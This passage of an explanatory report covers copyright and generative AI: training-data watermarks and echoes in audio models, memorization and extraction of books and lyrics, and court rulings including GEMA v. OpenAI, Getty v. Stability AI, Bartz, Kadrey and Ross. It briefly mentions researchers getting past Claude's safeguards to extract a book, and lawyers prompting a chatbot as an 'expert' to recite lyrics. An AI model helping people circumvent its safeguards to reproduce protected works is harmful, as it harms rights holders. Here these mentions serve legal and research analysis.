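AudioSeal failed because MusicGen's audio codec largely removed it before the model could learn it. The 10 Hz tone survived, but a developer can delete it with a simple filter. Detection also weakened as the share of marked clips fell, and the score was 0.68 when 10% of the clips contained the 440 Hz tone. A single label's catalog might be a much smaller share of a commercial training set. The researchers also added their marks at the end of training, when a model may retain more.

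Tralie, Amery and colleagues (2024) tested an older technique in *Hidden Echoes Survive Training in Audio To Audio Generative Instrument Models*. They added a faint echo to every training clip, one to two milliseconds after the original sound. Listeners barely notice an echo that close, but a standard calculation shows a peak at the exact delay. The researchers trained three kinds of model that turn one sound into another, such as a voice into a guitar. All three reproduced the echo, though it was weakest in the largest model. The researchers could still detect the echo after mixing the output with other instruments and separating it again. It also survived when they randomly changed the pitch of most clips during training, though it was weaker.

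A label could combine such echoes with the random choice that makes marker texts reliable. The study used delays between 50 and 100 samples, a range that contains 51 whole numbers. The label could pick one of these delays at random for its whole catalog and later check which delay is strongest in a model's output. If the developer never trained on the marked recordings, the label's delay would be the strongest at most 1 time in 51, a false-positive rate of about 2%. The echo might be too weak to detect, however, because the label could mark only its own recordings.

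Newer watermarks survive training better. *LambdaMark* (2026) reports strong detection after fine-tuning three audio generators on watermarked speech, but the result still needs testing on songs.

### Imitating an artist without copying a song

A model can sound like a singer without reproducing any of the singer's songs. Yuan and colleagues report that YuE can take on the voices of Billie Eilish and Faye Wong from a short reference recording while generating new lyrics and melodies. A version-identification model should give such an output a low similarity score, since the output contains no existing tune. An embedding that responds to timbre might give it a high score, but that would not be evidence of a copied song.

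In *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) studied how lyrics alone can point a model toward an artist. They used ACE-Step 1.5, an open-weight model that turns lyrics into songs, and gave it the lyrics of 2,000 songs, 20 by each of 100 artists. They did not name the artists and disguised any lyrics in which artists mention themselves. For each song, they recorded the numbers inside the part of the model that processes lyrics. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the artist from these numbers.

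The probe identified the right artist for 34.4% of songs it had not seen, where guessing would give 1%. A classifier based only on which words appeared in the lyrics was right for 8.5%. Genre explains only part of the result. Among 20 artists of the same genre, where guessing would give 5%, the probe was right 58.5% of the time for hip-hop and 33.8% for country.

Much less of this information reached the finished audio. A probe that used only the sound of the generated songs identified the artist 10.9% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the original recordings.

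The researchers separately tested for copied songs by using CLEWS to search the 2,000 originals for the closest matches to each generated song. ACE-Step can also write its own description of the music from the lyrics before it generates the song. The right original was among the ten closest matches for 5.5% of songs with this feature on and 2.2% with it off, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. Yet the feature made artists slightly harder to identify from the audio, and in rock the probe's accuracy fell from 20.8% to 13.0%. In informal listening, the researchers found that songs made with the feature kept more of the original's musical structure but often had the wrong kind of voice or instruments. They suggest the model may be reproducing covers from its training data.

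ACE-Step's training set is undocumented, and the researchers chose popular songs because the model had probably been trained on them. They did not run the same tests on songs released after training, so they cannot rule out that some of the resemblance comes from the lyrics. The same words with the same line lengths may lead to a similar structure even in a model that was not trained on the song.

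## Deciding whether a match or a trained model is a legal copy

When a tester finds a copied verse in a model's output, a court must still decide whether the verse infringes copyright and whether the model itself is an unlawful copy. Courts judge outputs by the rules they have long applied to books, songs and films. They have much less guidance on whether a model's weights are a copy, and courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions on that question a week apart in November 2025.

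### What a court asks about an output

In the United States, the claimant must first show actual copying, meaning that the disputed material came from the claimant's work. Two songwriters who arrive at the same tune independently do not infringe each other's copyright. Claimants rarely have direct proof of copying, so they usually show that the defendant had access to the work and that the similarities are hard to explain without copying. For a generative model, the work's presence in the training set is evidence of access, and a long near-verbatim match is evidence of copying.

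The court then asks whether the output is substantially similar to the original in its protected expression. Haviv and colleagues describe how the court first filters out facts, ideas and stock elements of the genre, then compares only what remains. The less original expression a work contains, the closer the match has to be to infringe. A news report made up mostly of facts has thin protection, which covers little more than verbatim copying. Even a retelling in new words can infringe a novel with developed characters and an elaborate plot, because its protection is thick.

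The tests vary by region. Lemley and Cooper explain that the federal appeals court for California and other western states first compares the works objectively, then considers the response of a lay observer. The federal appeals court in New York asks whether the defendant took "so much of what is pleasing to the ears of lay listeners". Neither court sets a percentage of the work that must be copied. Copying a small part is enough if that part contains more than a trivial amount of protected expression, so one copied chorus can make an otherwise new song infringing.

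### Why a similarity score can mislead

Lemley and Cooper note that models often memorize the standard copyright notice at the front of a book, even when they have memorized nothing else from it, because the same wording appears in many books. Reproducing the notice from a novel does not infringe the novelist's copyright, though the match can be long and perfect. But if a model retells a chapter in new sentences, keeping the same characters and the same events in the same order, a court could find infringement. A program that counts matching words may find no run longer than four or five in that retelling.

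Melodies have the same problem. "Frère Jacques" is a simple example. In C major it begins C–D–E–C and continues, after a repeat, with E–F–G. Suppose a model plays it six semitones higher, as F♯–G♯–A♯–F♯ and A♯–B–C♯. The two versions share no notes, so a program that compares pitches moment by moment finds no match. A listener recognizes the tune at once because the steps between the notes are the same: up two semitones, up two, down four. If the tune were in copyright, the higher version could infringe.

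The opposite error can occur when a song puts a new melody over another song's chords. If the two recordings also share a guitar sound and tempo, an audio embedding such as CLAP may score them as very similar. Anyone may use a stock chord progression, so the second song may have taken nothing that copyright protects. Whatever the score, an examiner's report should therefore identify the matching passage and explain what is original in it.

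### Whether the user or the provider made the copy

A Munich court rejected OpenAI's argument that users are responsible for a chatbot's output because it produces nothing until they enter a prompt, according to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*. The court held that the provider controls the output when the prompt is simple, such as a question about a song's lyrics. Control can pass to a user who deliberately provokes an infringing output.

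US law may give the user's role more weight. Haviv and colleagues cite *CoStar v. LoopNet*, a 2004 ruling that direct liability requires more than owning a machine that others use to make illegal copies. A provider could argue that its model is such a machine. The argument is stronger if the user pasted in a lyric and asked for it back, and weaker if the provider chose the training data and the user typed only a title.

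The EU's highest court may soon rule on a related question. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that one of the court's advisers has suggested Google could be liable for infringing responses from its Gemini chatbot. An examiner should keep the full prompt with every output, because how someone obtained the text can change who the defendant is.

### The case that a model contains copies

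US law defines a copy as a material object that holds a work in a form stable enough for someone to perceive, reproduce or communicate it, with or without a machine. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model's weights can meet this definition. They say a model has memorized a work if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of the work from the model. That model's weights are stored on a disk and do not change between uses, and a computer can reproduce the work from them.

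On this view, a model can be a legal copy of a book it has memorized even though nobody can point to the particular numbers that encode the book, because the law covers storage by any method, including methods invented later. In a well-known comparison, ChatGPT is a blurry JPEG of the web. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that some parts of the picture are much less blurry than others, and that memorized works remain almost perfectly sharp.

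Lemley and Cooper would require a probability of extraction high enough to rule out coincidence, but even a small probability can meet that requirement. They report tests on books published after a model's training, including sequels to books in its training set, where the model's chance of producing a given passage was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶. A passage with a 1-in-1,000 chance is at least ten trillion times more likely than that, so it would count as memorized.

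### Where a threshold might lie

Lemley and Cooper accept that such a passage is memorized in the technical sense but doubt that a US court would always call it a copy. The statute gives little help because, under a literal reading, a work is fixed in a copy only if the author made or authorized that copy, so no infringing copy could exist. Courts have ignored this reading, and Lemley and Cooper look instead at how earlier cases treated computers.

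Whether a file or program contains a copy of a work depends on how much of the work a person must supply to get it out. A JPEG file contains a copy of a picture, even though compression has discarded some detail, because a person only has to open the file to see the picture. Microsoft Word can produce any novel, but it doesn't contain a copy because someone has to type the novel in.

By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B contains *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, because it generates the whole book from a short opening by a method with no random element. Lemley and Cooper also put the chance of extracting each 50-token passage in the book at over 95%. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier study of open-weight models, in which passages with at least a 50% chance covered only 43% of the book. Lemley and Cooper's conclusion does not depend on the 95% figure, because extracting the whole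 book is enough evidence. Meta also trained on *Sandman Slim*, but the same procedure produced a new story about the same hero, so they see no copy of that book in the model.

The difficult cases are passages that a model outputs only once in hundreds or thousands of tries. Lemley and Cooper compare the model to an enormous decision tree that branches at every token. If the branch that spells out a page of a novel is a stored copy, then every other branch seems to be one too, and the model would contain more texts than atoms in the observable universe. They tentatively conclude that the model holds a set of ingredients, and that the page comes into existence only when the system generates it.

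They also give the best objection to this. The branch that matches the novel may have a chance of only 1 in 1,000 and still be far more likely than any of its rivals, which may each have a chance of 1 in 100 million. A search for the most probable text can then return the page every time, even though random sampling almost never does, so the number of random tries is a poor threshold. They propose testing whether someone can get the work out with relatively little effort, but they don't specify how much effort that is.

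One awkward result is that a model could legally become a copy without any change to its weights, because researchers found a better way to extract training data from it. Lemley and Cooper call their own answer unsatisfying as policy. They would prefer a rule based only on outputs. Courts might reach such a rule by extending rulings that data held in a buffer for a few seconds is not a copy. Lemley has represented defendants in copyright suits over models from Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic, but was not working for any clients as of July 2026.

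### The case for keeping memorization separate

Haviv and colleagues argue that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement, and that extracting a work from a model does not establish that the model is a copy of it. They say courts dealing with earlier technologies asked whether people could retrieve a work by ordinary means. Standard software opens a PDF and displays its contents. An encrypted PDF contains the same information, but is arguably not a copy if nobody has the key.

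Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to recovering a deleted file from a hard drive, which takes special techniques, effort and some knowledge of what was there. The researchers who extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby*, for example, prompted the model with other passages from the book. Mathematical work on learning shows that a model may need to retain information about its training data, but it cannot establish whether that information is protected expression or unprotected fact. They would therefore have testers measure the risk of infringing outputs rather than examine the contents of the weights.

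Lemley and Cooper reply that a prompt affects whether memorized text becomes visible, but not whether training put it in the weights. They sympathize with an output-based rule but doubt that it describes current US law. Courts protect unpublished letters that nobody was meant to read, and the statute defines a copy the same way for infringement and for protection.

Comparing a model to an encrypted file is fair if the model reproduces a page only after thousands of tailored prompts. The comparison fits Llama 3.1 70B badly, because a 300-page novel could be extracted from it using only the book's first 60 tokens. Anyone can read those in a bookshop. The table applies each position to three kinds of test result.

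| Test result | Cooper and Grimmelmann | Lemley and Cooper | Haviv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short prompt reliably returns the whole book | The model contains a copy | The model contains a copy | Extraction alone does not settle it |
| A long passage appears once in 1,000 tries | The model contains a copy of that passage | Probably no copy, unless a better method returns it reliably | Extraction alone does not settle it |
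| Thorough testing finds nothing | No evidence of a copy | No copy, as far as current methods can tell | No evidence of a copy |

No US court has yet chosen between these positions. Several have rejected the separate claim that a model is an unlawful adaptation of every work it was trained on. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* called that idea "nonsensical". Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that he did not analyze weights as copies and discussed memorization only as a possible harm to the market for the books.

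### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, a collecting society, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". The Munich court, LG München I, ruled on 11 November 2025. The official German text of the judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), records that the lyrics were in the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI ran its service from several European locations, including one in Germany.

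GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what a song's words were or how its chorus went. The answers contained the lyrics with some alterations. For some tests, the lawyers set up a custom version of the chatbot with web search switched off and told it that it was an expert who could reproduce lyrics correctly. That instruction made the model more likely to answer but contained no lyrics, so the words had to come from the model's weights.

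The court compared the answers with the originals and concluded that the models had memorized the songs. PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) reports that the court found the lyrics too long to match by chance. Under German law, a reproduction must give the work a physical form from which people can perceive it, at least indirectly. The court held that the weights met this requirement even though the model stored the lyrics only as probabilities and nobody could isolate a separate block of data for each song.

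OpenAI also relied on the German exception for text and data mining. The court divided the process into stages, which Förster (2026) sets out in a table. The exception covers copies made while preparing the training data, such as converting text into tokens. It does not cover memorization during training, because a lyric that stays in the model does more than prepare for an analysis. GEMA had declared an opt-out on its website, but under this reasoning the exception would not cover memorized lyrics even if the rights holder had never opted out.

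The court banned OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in its models or its chatbot's answers, and ordered it to disclose how much it used them and what it earned, and to pay damages. GEMA lost only a smaller claim, that wrongly attributing altered lyrics to their writers violated the writers' personality rights. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court saw no need to refer the case to the EU's highest court because it considered the law on both reproduction and mining clear.

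The judgment is not final, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The lower court has meanwhile extended its reasoning to music in its July 2026 ruling against Suno. According to n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026), the songs in that case included "Mambo No. 5" and again "Atemlos", this time as a composition.

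### Getty Images v. Stability AI

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, in the High Court in London. Justice Joanna Smith decided the case, *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), on 4 November. By then Getty had abandoned its claim about training, because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK. It had also dropped its copyright claim about outputs, after Stability blocked the prompts in question.

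Getty's remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which concerns people who deal in infringing copies that somebody else may have made. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), Getty had to prove that Stability had imported the model into the UK or dealt in it there, that the model was an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew or had reason to believe that it was an infringing copy.

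Getty won two of the disputed points. The judge accepted that an article can be intangible, so software qualifies. She also held that offering the weights for download to people in the UK counts as importing them. Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* notes that she did not extend this to DreamStudio, Stability's online service.

The claim failed because the court found that the weights were not an infringing copy. Getty did not allege that they contained its photographs. It relied on a provision under which an imported article infringes if "its making" in the UK would have been an infringement (Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*). Making Stable Diffusion had involved copying Getty's photographs, so Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy whether or not any photograph remained in it.

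In Getty Images v Stability AI, the judge held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work. In an earlier English case, a memory chip had counted as an infringing copy while it briefly held the work. Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained a copy and were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" during training. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, both sides agreed that the weights store no visual information from the training images.

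The court also had unchallenged expert evidence that the weights, at 3.44 gigabytes, were far too small to hold all the training pictures. The weights could still hold a few, since Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had extracted around 100 from version 1.4 (*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, 2023). The judge did not have to address that possibility because Getty had not claimed that any of its own pictures were in the weights.

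In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal because, as the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) records, no court had considered the point before and reasonable lawyers could disagree about what the statute means. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case reached the Court of Appeal for a hearing in 2026. The appeal does not cover the claims Getty abandoned. The judge dismissed those claims and had the order state that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest the court had ruled on them.

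### Why the two courts disagreed

Most of the difference comes from the evidence. GEMA showed the court that the model reproduced its lyrics in response to simple questions. Getty accepted that the weights did not contain its photographs but argued that the model was still an infringing copy. On the English judge's reasoning, a model that did store a photograph could be an infringing copy, so a claimant who had extracted its own picture from a model would have a much stronger case.

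Popular lyrics are also on many websites, so they were probably repeated in the training data far more often than most of the pictures in Stable Diffusion's training set. A British claimant with famous lyrics might therefore succeed where Getty failed, and a German photographer might lose if the picture had rarely been copied.

Differences between the British and German statutes had less effect than the outcomes suggest. British law also treats electronic storage in any medium as a reproduction, so its definition of copying is not obviously narrower than the German one. The statute mattered mainly because Getty could not show that the training took place in the UK and therefore had to rely on rules about dealing in infringing copies, while GEMA could rely on the basic right of reproduction.

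The English judge contrasted learned patterns with stored copies, whereas the Munich court held that a work can be stored as learned patterns. If a model recited a lyric every time it was asked, a British court would have to decide whether the English judge's contrast still holds.

### Consequences for anyone who distributes weights

If upheld on appeal, the Munich rulings could also affect companies that had no part in training a model. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes the order against OpenAI as a ban on storing the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it there could face the same claim as the developer.

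In the UK, liability could depend on how the model is distributed. Taylor Wessing (2026) observes that if Getty wins its appeal, weights that people in the UK can download would be infringing copies, but a model that runs on servers abroad presumably would not. Stability could then avoid liability by offering only the online version. To be liable, a distributor must also have had reason to believe that it was dealing in an infringing copy. A distributor that had received a detailed report showing that a particular work could be extracted from the model would find that hard to deny.

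US law could also treat open-weight models more harshly. Lemley and Cooper point out that a company such as OpenAI keeps its copies of a model in-house, while an open-weight developer makes new copies each time it distributes the model. They think the harsher treatment follows from the statute, but they see no policy reason for it because open models are no more harmful.

They also suggest a defense that would help hosted services more than open-weight developers. US courts sometimes excuse copying that nobody would notice, such as a picture that appears for a moment in the background of a film. A court might treat a memorized book the same way if a chatbot's safeguards made the book practically impossible to extract. No court has yet accepted this argument, and this kind of defense usually fails. It would be especially hard for an open-weight developer to use, because people who download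 the weights can run them without the safeguards. Even if the defense fails, a copy in the weights might still be fair use.

Possible penalties include destroying the model, which claimants have requested in several US cases. Removing a single work from the model instead is very difficult and can damage it in other ways. Even if a developer produced a corrected version, copies people had already downloaded would remain in use.

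A distributor cannot check every work in advance. The study of books in open-weight models took more than a year of GPU time, according to Lemley and Cooper, and covered only about 0.1% of Books3, which is a small part of Llama's training data. A distributor can still test the works that a model is most likely to have memorized, such as famous novels and popular lyrics.

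## Judging fair use in the United States

A developer that copied protected works without permission can still avoid liability in the United States if the copying was fair use. The developer has to prove this, and courts decide it case by case, so a ruling about one model is a poor guide to another that was trained or sold differently. The copyright statute lists four factors for courts to weigh together:

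1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part was
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value

A court may have to apply the factors separately to each use of a work. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled on an Andy Warhol portrait of the musician Prince, based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. It judged only one use of the portrait, licensing it to a magazine, and did not decide whether other uses were fair. A developer that downloads a book, keeps it, trains on it and sells access to the model uses the book in several ways, and one can be fair when another is not.

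### How the factors apply to training

Under the first factor, courts ask whether a use is transformative, meaning it has a new purpose or character. Developers rely on a 2015 ruling about Google, which had scanned millions of books to make them searchable. An appeals court in New York found this fair because the search tool gave information about the books and did not replace them. Developers say that training likewise uses books only to learn patterns of language. Rights holders answer that a music generator is trained on songs to make more songs.

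The second factor favors owners of novels, songs and pictures over owners of factual works, but it seldom decides a case. The third can count against developers because training copies entire works. Courts accept this if the purpose requires it, and they also consider how much of the work reaches the public. Google, for example, copied whole books but showed searchers only short snippets.

Most of the argument is about the fourth factor. Rights holders claim three kinds of harm: outputs that reproduce the original and so replace it, license fees the developer did not pay, and market dilution. Market dilution is the theory that large numbers of AI-made works harm the market for human works even when none of them copies any particular work.

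### Bartz v. Anthropic

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2024. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books from sources such as Library Genesis. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the files in a permanent library and chose training material from it.

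Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled on 23 June 2025. He judged each use separately.

| Use | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training models on the books | Fair | Anthropic used the books to build a system that writes new text |
| Scanning printed books it had bought | Fair | Each scan replaced a paper copy, and Anthropic did not share the files |
| Keeping pirated books in its library | Not fair | The files took the place of copies that Anthropic could have bought |

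Alsup compared the model to a reader who learns to write from other people's books. The plaintiffs had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing text, and he noted that the case would be different if it had. Researchers have since extracted nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although they had to get past its safeguards. An author with similar evidence could argue that Alsup's reasoning on training doesn't cover their claim.

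After the ruling, Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated library. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work, with the highest amounts reserved for willful infringement. Alsup had let the authors represent the owners of nearly half a million other books, so Anthropic faced at least $360 million in damages and in theory more than $70 billion. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, and to destroy the pirated files. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the settlement's approval to July 2026.

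Anthropic had already won on training and was paying to end the claims over pirated copies, so Mills overstates the settlement in calling it a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. A developer that bought and scanned its books would have much less reason to pay $3,000 for each. The settlement also leaves authors free to sue over Claude's outputs.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided a suit that Richard Kadrey and twelve other authors had brought against Meta. Meta had approached publishers about licenses, then downloaded books from pirate libraries and used them to train its Llama models. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, and he accepted that Meta needed to copy whole books for it. Chhabria ruled for Meta, mainly because of how the authors had argued the fourth factor.

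The plaintiffs claimed that Llama could reproduce parts of their books. But Meta's expert, using prompts designed to extract memorized text, could not get more than 50 words from any of them. The usual minimum for claiming memorization is about 37 words, so this result does not rule out that Llama had memorized short passages. But it does make it implausible that anyone would use Llama instead of buying the books.

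The authors also claimed harm from lost license fees, but Chhabria rejected this argument as circular. Anyone who copies a work without paying deprives its owner of a possible fee, so if that loss counted as harm, the fourth factor would favor the owner in every case.

Chhabria thought market dilution was the argument that could have won, but the authors barely raised it and offered no evidence for it. Meta had filed an expert's analysis finding that Llama had no effect on sales of the authors' books. Chhabria wrote that his ruling did not make Meta's training lawful and that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. The authors had not sued as a class, so the ruling binds only the thirteen who sued.

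### Pirated copies

Alsup doubted that any later use could excuse downloading a pirated copy when the developer could have bought the book. Anthropic's position was worse still because it kept books that it had decided not to train on. Chhabria thought a download should be judged by its ultimate purpose, so if Meta downloaded a book to train on it, the download had a transformative purpose too. He said piracy could still count against a developer, for example if its downloads helped keep the pirate libraries running.

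The U.S. Copyright Office said in its May 2025 report on training that knowingly using pirated works should weigh against fair use but not decide the matter by itself.

Chhabria left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed books. Meta had used BitTorrent, whose users usually send pieces of a file to others while downloading it. Sending books to strangers does nothing to train a model, so it would be harder for a developer to defend under the first factor.

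### Whether market dilution counts

Chhabria argued that a model can cause harm under the fourth factor even if nothing it writes resembles a particular book closely enough to infringe. For example, if people use a model to write thousands of cheap romance novels, readers who buy them may buy fewer novels by human authors. He considered this harm relevant because the developer copied protected works to build a tool that can produce competing ones in huge numbers. He thought famous novelists might lose few sales, but talented new ones might never find enough readers to keep writing.

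Alsup had rejected the same argument, saying the authors' complaint was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books. Chhabria replied that teaching a child to write does not give everyone else the means to produce countless competing books.

The Copyright Office sided with the dilution theory, though it acknowledged that the theory was untested. It pointed out that the statute refers to any effect on a work's potential market or value, not only to sales lost to copies. The Office thought that training would often be transformative, but that a developer goes beyond established fair use if it uses vast numbers of works commercially to make content that competes with them in existing markets, especially if it obtained the works illegally.

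The Justice Department took the opposite position on 1 September 2026, in a statement filed in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026), in *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*, summarizes the department's two reasons for calling dilution "deeply flawed". The first is that generating text is a separate use from training, so its effects are irrelevant to whether training was fair. The second is that a new work in the same genre is ordinary competition unless it is substantially similar to the original.

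The first reason fits badly with the rest of the statement. The department argues that training is transformative because people can use the finished model for tasks such as editing an email or translating a passage. It is hard to see why a court should count useful outputs under the first factor but ignore harmful ones under the fourth.

The second reason is harder to answer. Copyright has never let a romance novelist stop other people from writing romances, but the dilution theory would let the novelist count those writers' sales as harm. Chhabria's reply depends on how the competition arose, since an ordinary rival did not have to copy the novelist's books without permission to compete.

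In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026), the law professor Matthew Sag agrees with the department on dilution, taking the same position as in a brief he co-wrote for the appeal in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. He adds that Chhabria's discussion of dilution does not bind other courts, because it was not necessary to his decision, and that Judge Stein is free to ignore the department's statement. Fischer and Flynn (2026) report in *Scoop* that the filing surprised key government agencies.

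### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, publishes court opinions with headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law written by its editors. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes. Ross Intelligence, a startup, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from about ten million opinions.

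*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how Ross obtained its training data by hiring LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions. The writers labeled every passage as great, good, topical or irrelevant. They used thousands of headnotes to write the questions, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The search engine therefore learned from the decisions of Westlaw's editors about which passage stated which point of law.

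Headnotes often follow the wording of the opinion, so a question that resembled a headnote might have come from the opinion instead. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, therefore compared all three texts. He examined 2,830 headnotes and ruled that Ross had infringed 2,243 of them, where the question was so close to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. An examiner could use the same method wherever a protected text is based on a public one.

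Bibas (2025) ruled against fair use on 11 February 2025, reversing much of his earlier decision in the case. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, he found that the first and fourth factors favored Thomson Reuters. The other two favored Ross because the headnotes were not very creative and Ross's customers never saw them.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called it an ordinary copyright case. The court found the headnotes original enough to be protected because the editors had to choose which points to cover and how to express them. It also found that Ross had used them for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's, since training was only an intermediate step toward a competing service. Ross advertised its product as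 a rival to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched to it. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court as calling the use "minimally transformative at best".

Ross closed its service in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit (Brinsa, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, 2026). It still intended to ask all the judges of the Third Circuit to rehear the case, according to PayAuthors' *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing* (2026). It also plans to seek review by the Supreme Court, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court* (2026).

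### What Ross means for generative models

This was the first ruling by a US appeals court on training AI with copyrighted works. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges took care to say the case was not about generative AI, but that copyright lawyers expect the ruling's reasoning to be tested almost immediately in pending suits. The ruling does not bind the courts in California, New York and Massachusetts that are hearing the main generative AI cases.

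Interest groups disagree about the ruling. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that it is bad news for developers. Authors Alliance (2026) argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* that the court did fair use a disservice and got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect an expression if there are only a few ways to express the idea behind it. There may be only a few good ways to summarize a point of law in one sentence, but there are many ways to write a novel or a song, so the merger criticism has little bearing on most generative cases.

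Ross lost even though its search engine showed customers only passages from public court opinions, and none of Thomson Reuters's protected text. A developer that blocks every infringing output could therefore still lose if its product does the same job as the works it was trained on.

Developers can also distinguish their cases from Ross's on the facts. Ross used the headnotes for the same task that Westlaw performs, matching legal questions with passages. A general chatbot trained on novels is mostly used for things other than reading for pleasure. A music generator is closer to Ross's product, because listeners could play its songs instead of the recordings it was trained on. Its developer could still argue, as Ross could not, that the model creates new works.

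### Lost license fees

Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training licenses as harm, but Judge Bibas did count harm to a potential market for AI training data. Mills reads the Third Circuit's decision as ruling out fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court summarized its reasons more narrowly, citing a very similar purpose and direct competition.

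US courts have a partial answer to the problem of circularity. In 1994 the appeals court in New York held that lost fees count if the market for licenses is traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Applying this idea to AI, the Copyright Office concluded that lost fees should count wherever licensing is practical. Every licensing deal that a developer signs gives rights holders evidence that it is.

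Several licensing deals between music labels and AI companies now exist. Boisvert (2026) reports in *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* that Suno trains on music under a deal with Warner. In *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*, Moon (2026) describes Sony as the only major label without a deal with Udio, a competitor of Suno. Sony could use the other labels' deals to show that Udio could have paid for Sony's recordings too.

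Sag argues that licensing will not work for the largest language models. Developers can make deals for valuable collections with a single owner, such as the discussion site Reddit, but these cover a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens that a leading model needs. The Justice Department adds that only the largest technology companies could afford the fees, and warns that paid licensing would put US companies at a disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). These arguments are much weaker for recorded music, because three companies control a large share of it.

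### Evidence an examiner can supply

| Factor | Evidence that helps the rights holder | Evidence that helps the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Advertising or internal messages that present the product as a substitute, and pirated source files | Usage records showing that people mostly use the model for other tasks |
| Nature of the work | Proof that the work is creative or unpublished | Proof that it is mostly factual |
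| Amount used | Long passages extracted from the public product with ordinary prompts | Working filters, and tests showing that the model needs whole works |
| Effect on the market | Falling sales linked to AI-made works, and signed training licenses | Steady sales, and failed attempts to obtain licenses |

Extraction results are relevant to the third and fourth factors only if they reflect what customers can get. An examiner should therefore test the product with its safeguards on, use prompts that a customer might type, and report how many attempts it took to extract each passage. US courts have yet to decide whether a model's weights are themselves a copy. If they are, the developer would need to show that this copy is also fair use.

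The source of the files matters most under Alsup's approach. Useful records include download logs, file names, the date of each copy, and any sign that the developer kept works it never trained on. If the developer used BitTorrent, the examiner should also look for records of uploads. The examiner then has to match each file to a registered work, because US law generally allows statutory damages only if the owner registered the copyright before the infringement began or within three months of publication.

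Showing market dilution requires sales data and a comparison. For example, if sales fall by 12% in a category of e-books with many AI-written titles and by 4% in a similar category with few, AI-written books account for a drop of about eight percentage points, assuming that sales in both categories would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

That figure still does not measure the harm caused by the developer's copying. Chhabria pointed out that the court would have to compare the harm with the harm that would have occurred if developers could not copy the authors' books. If a model trained only on licensed and public-domain text would have caused six of the eight points, the copying accounts for the other two. Estimating the copying's share requires either a model trained without the disputed works or an expert's judgment of how such a model would perform, and the rights holder usually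 has neither at the start of a case.

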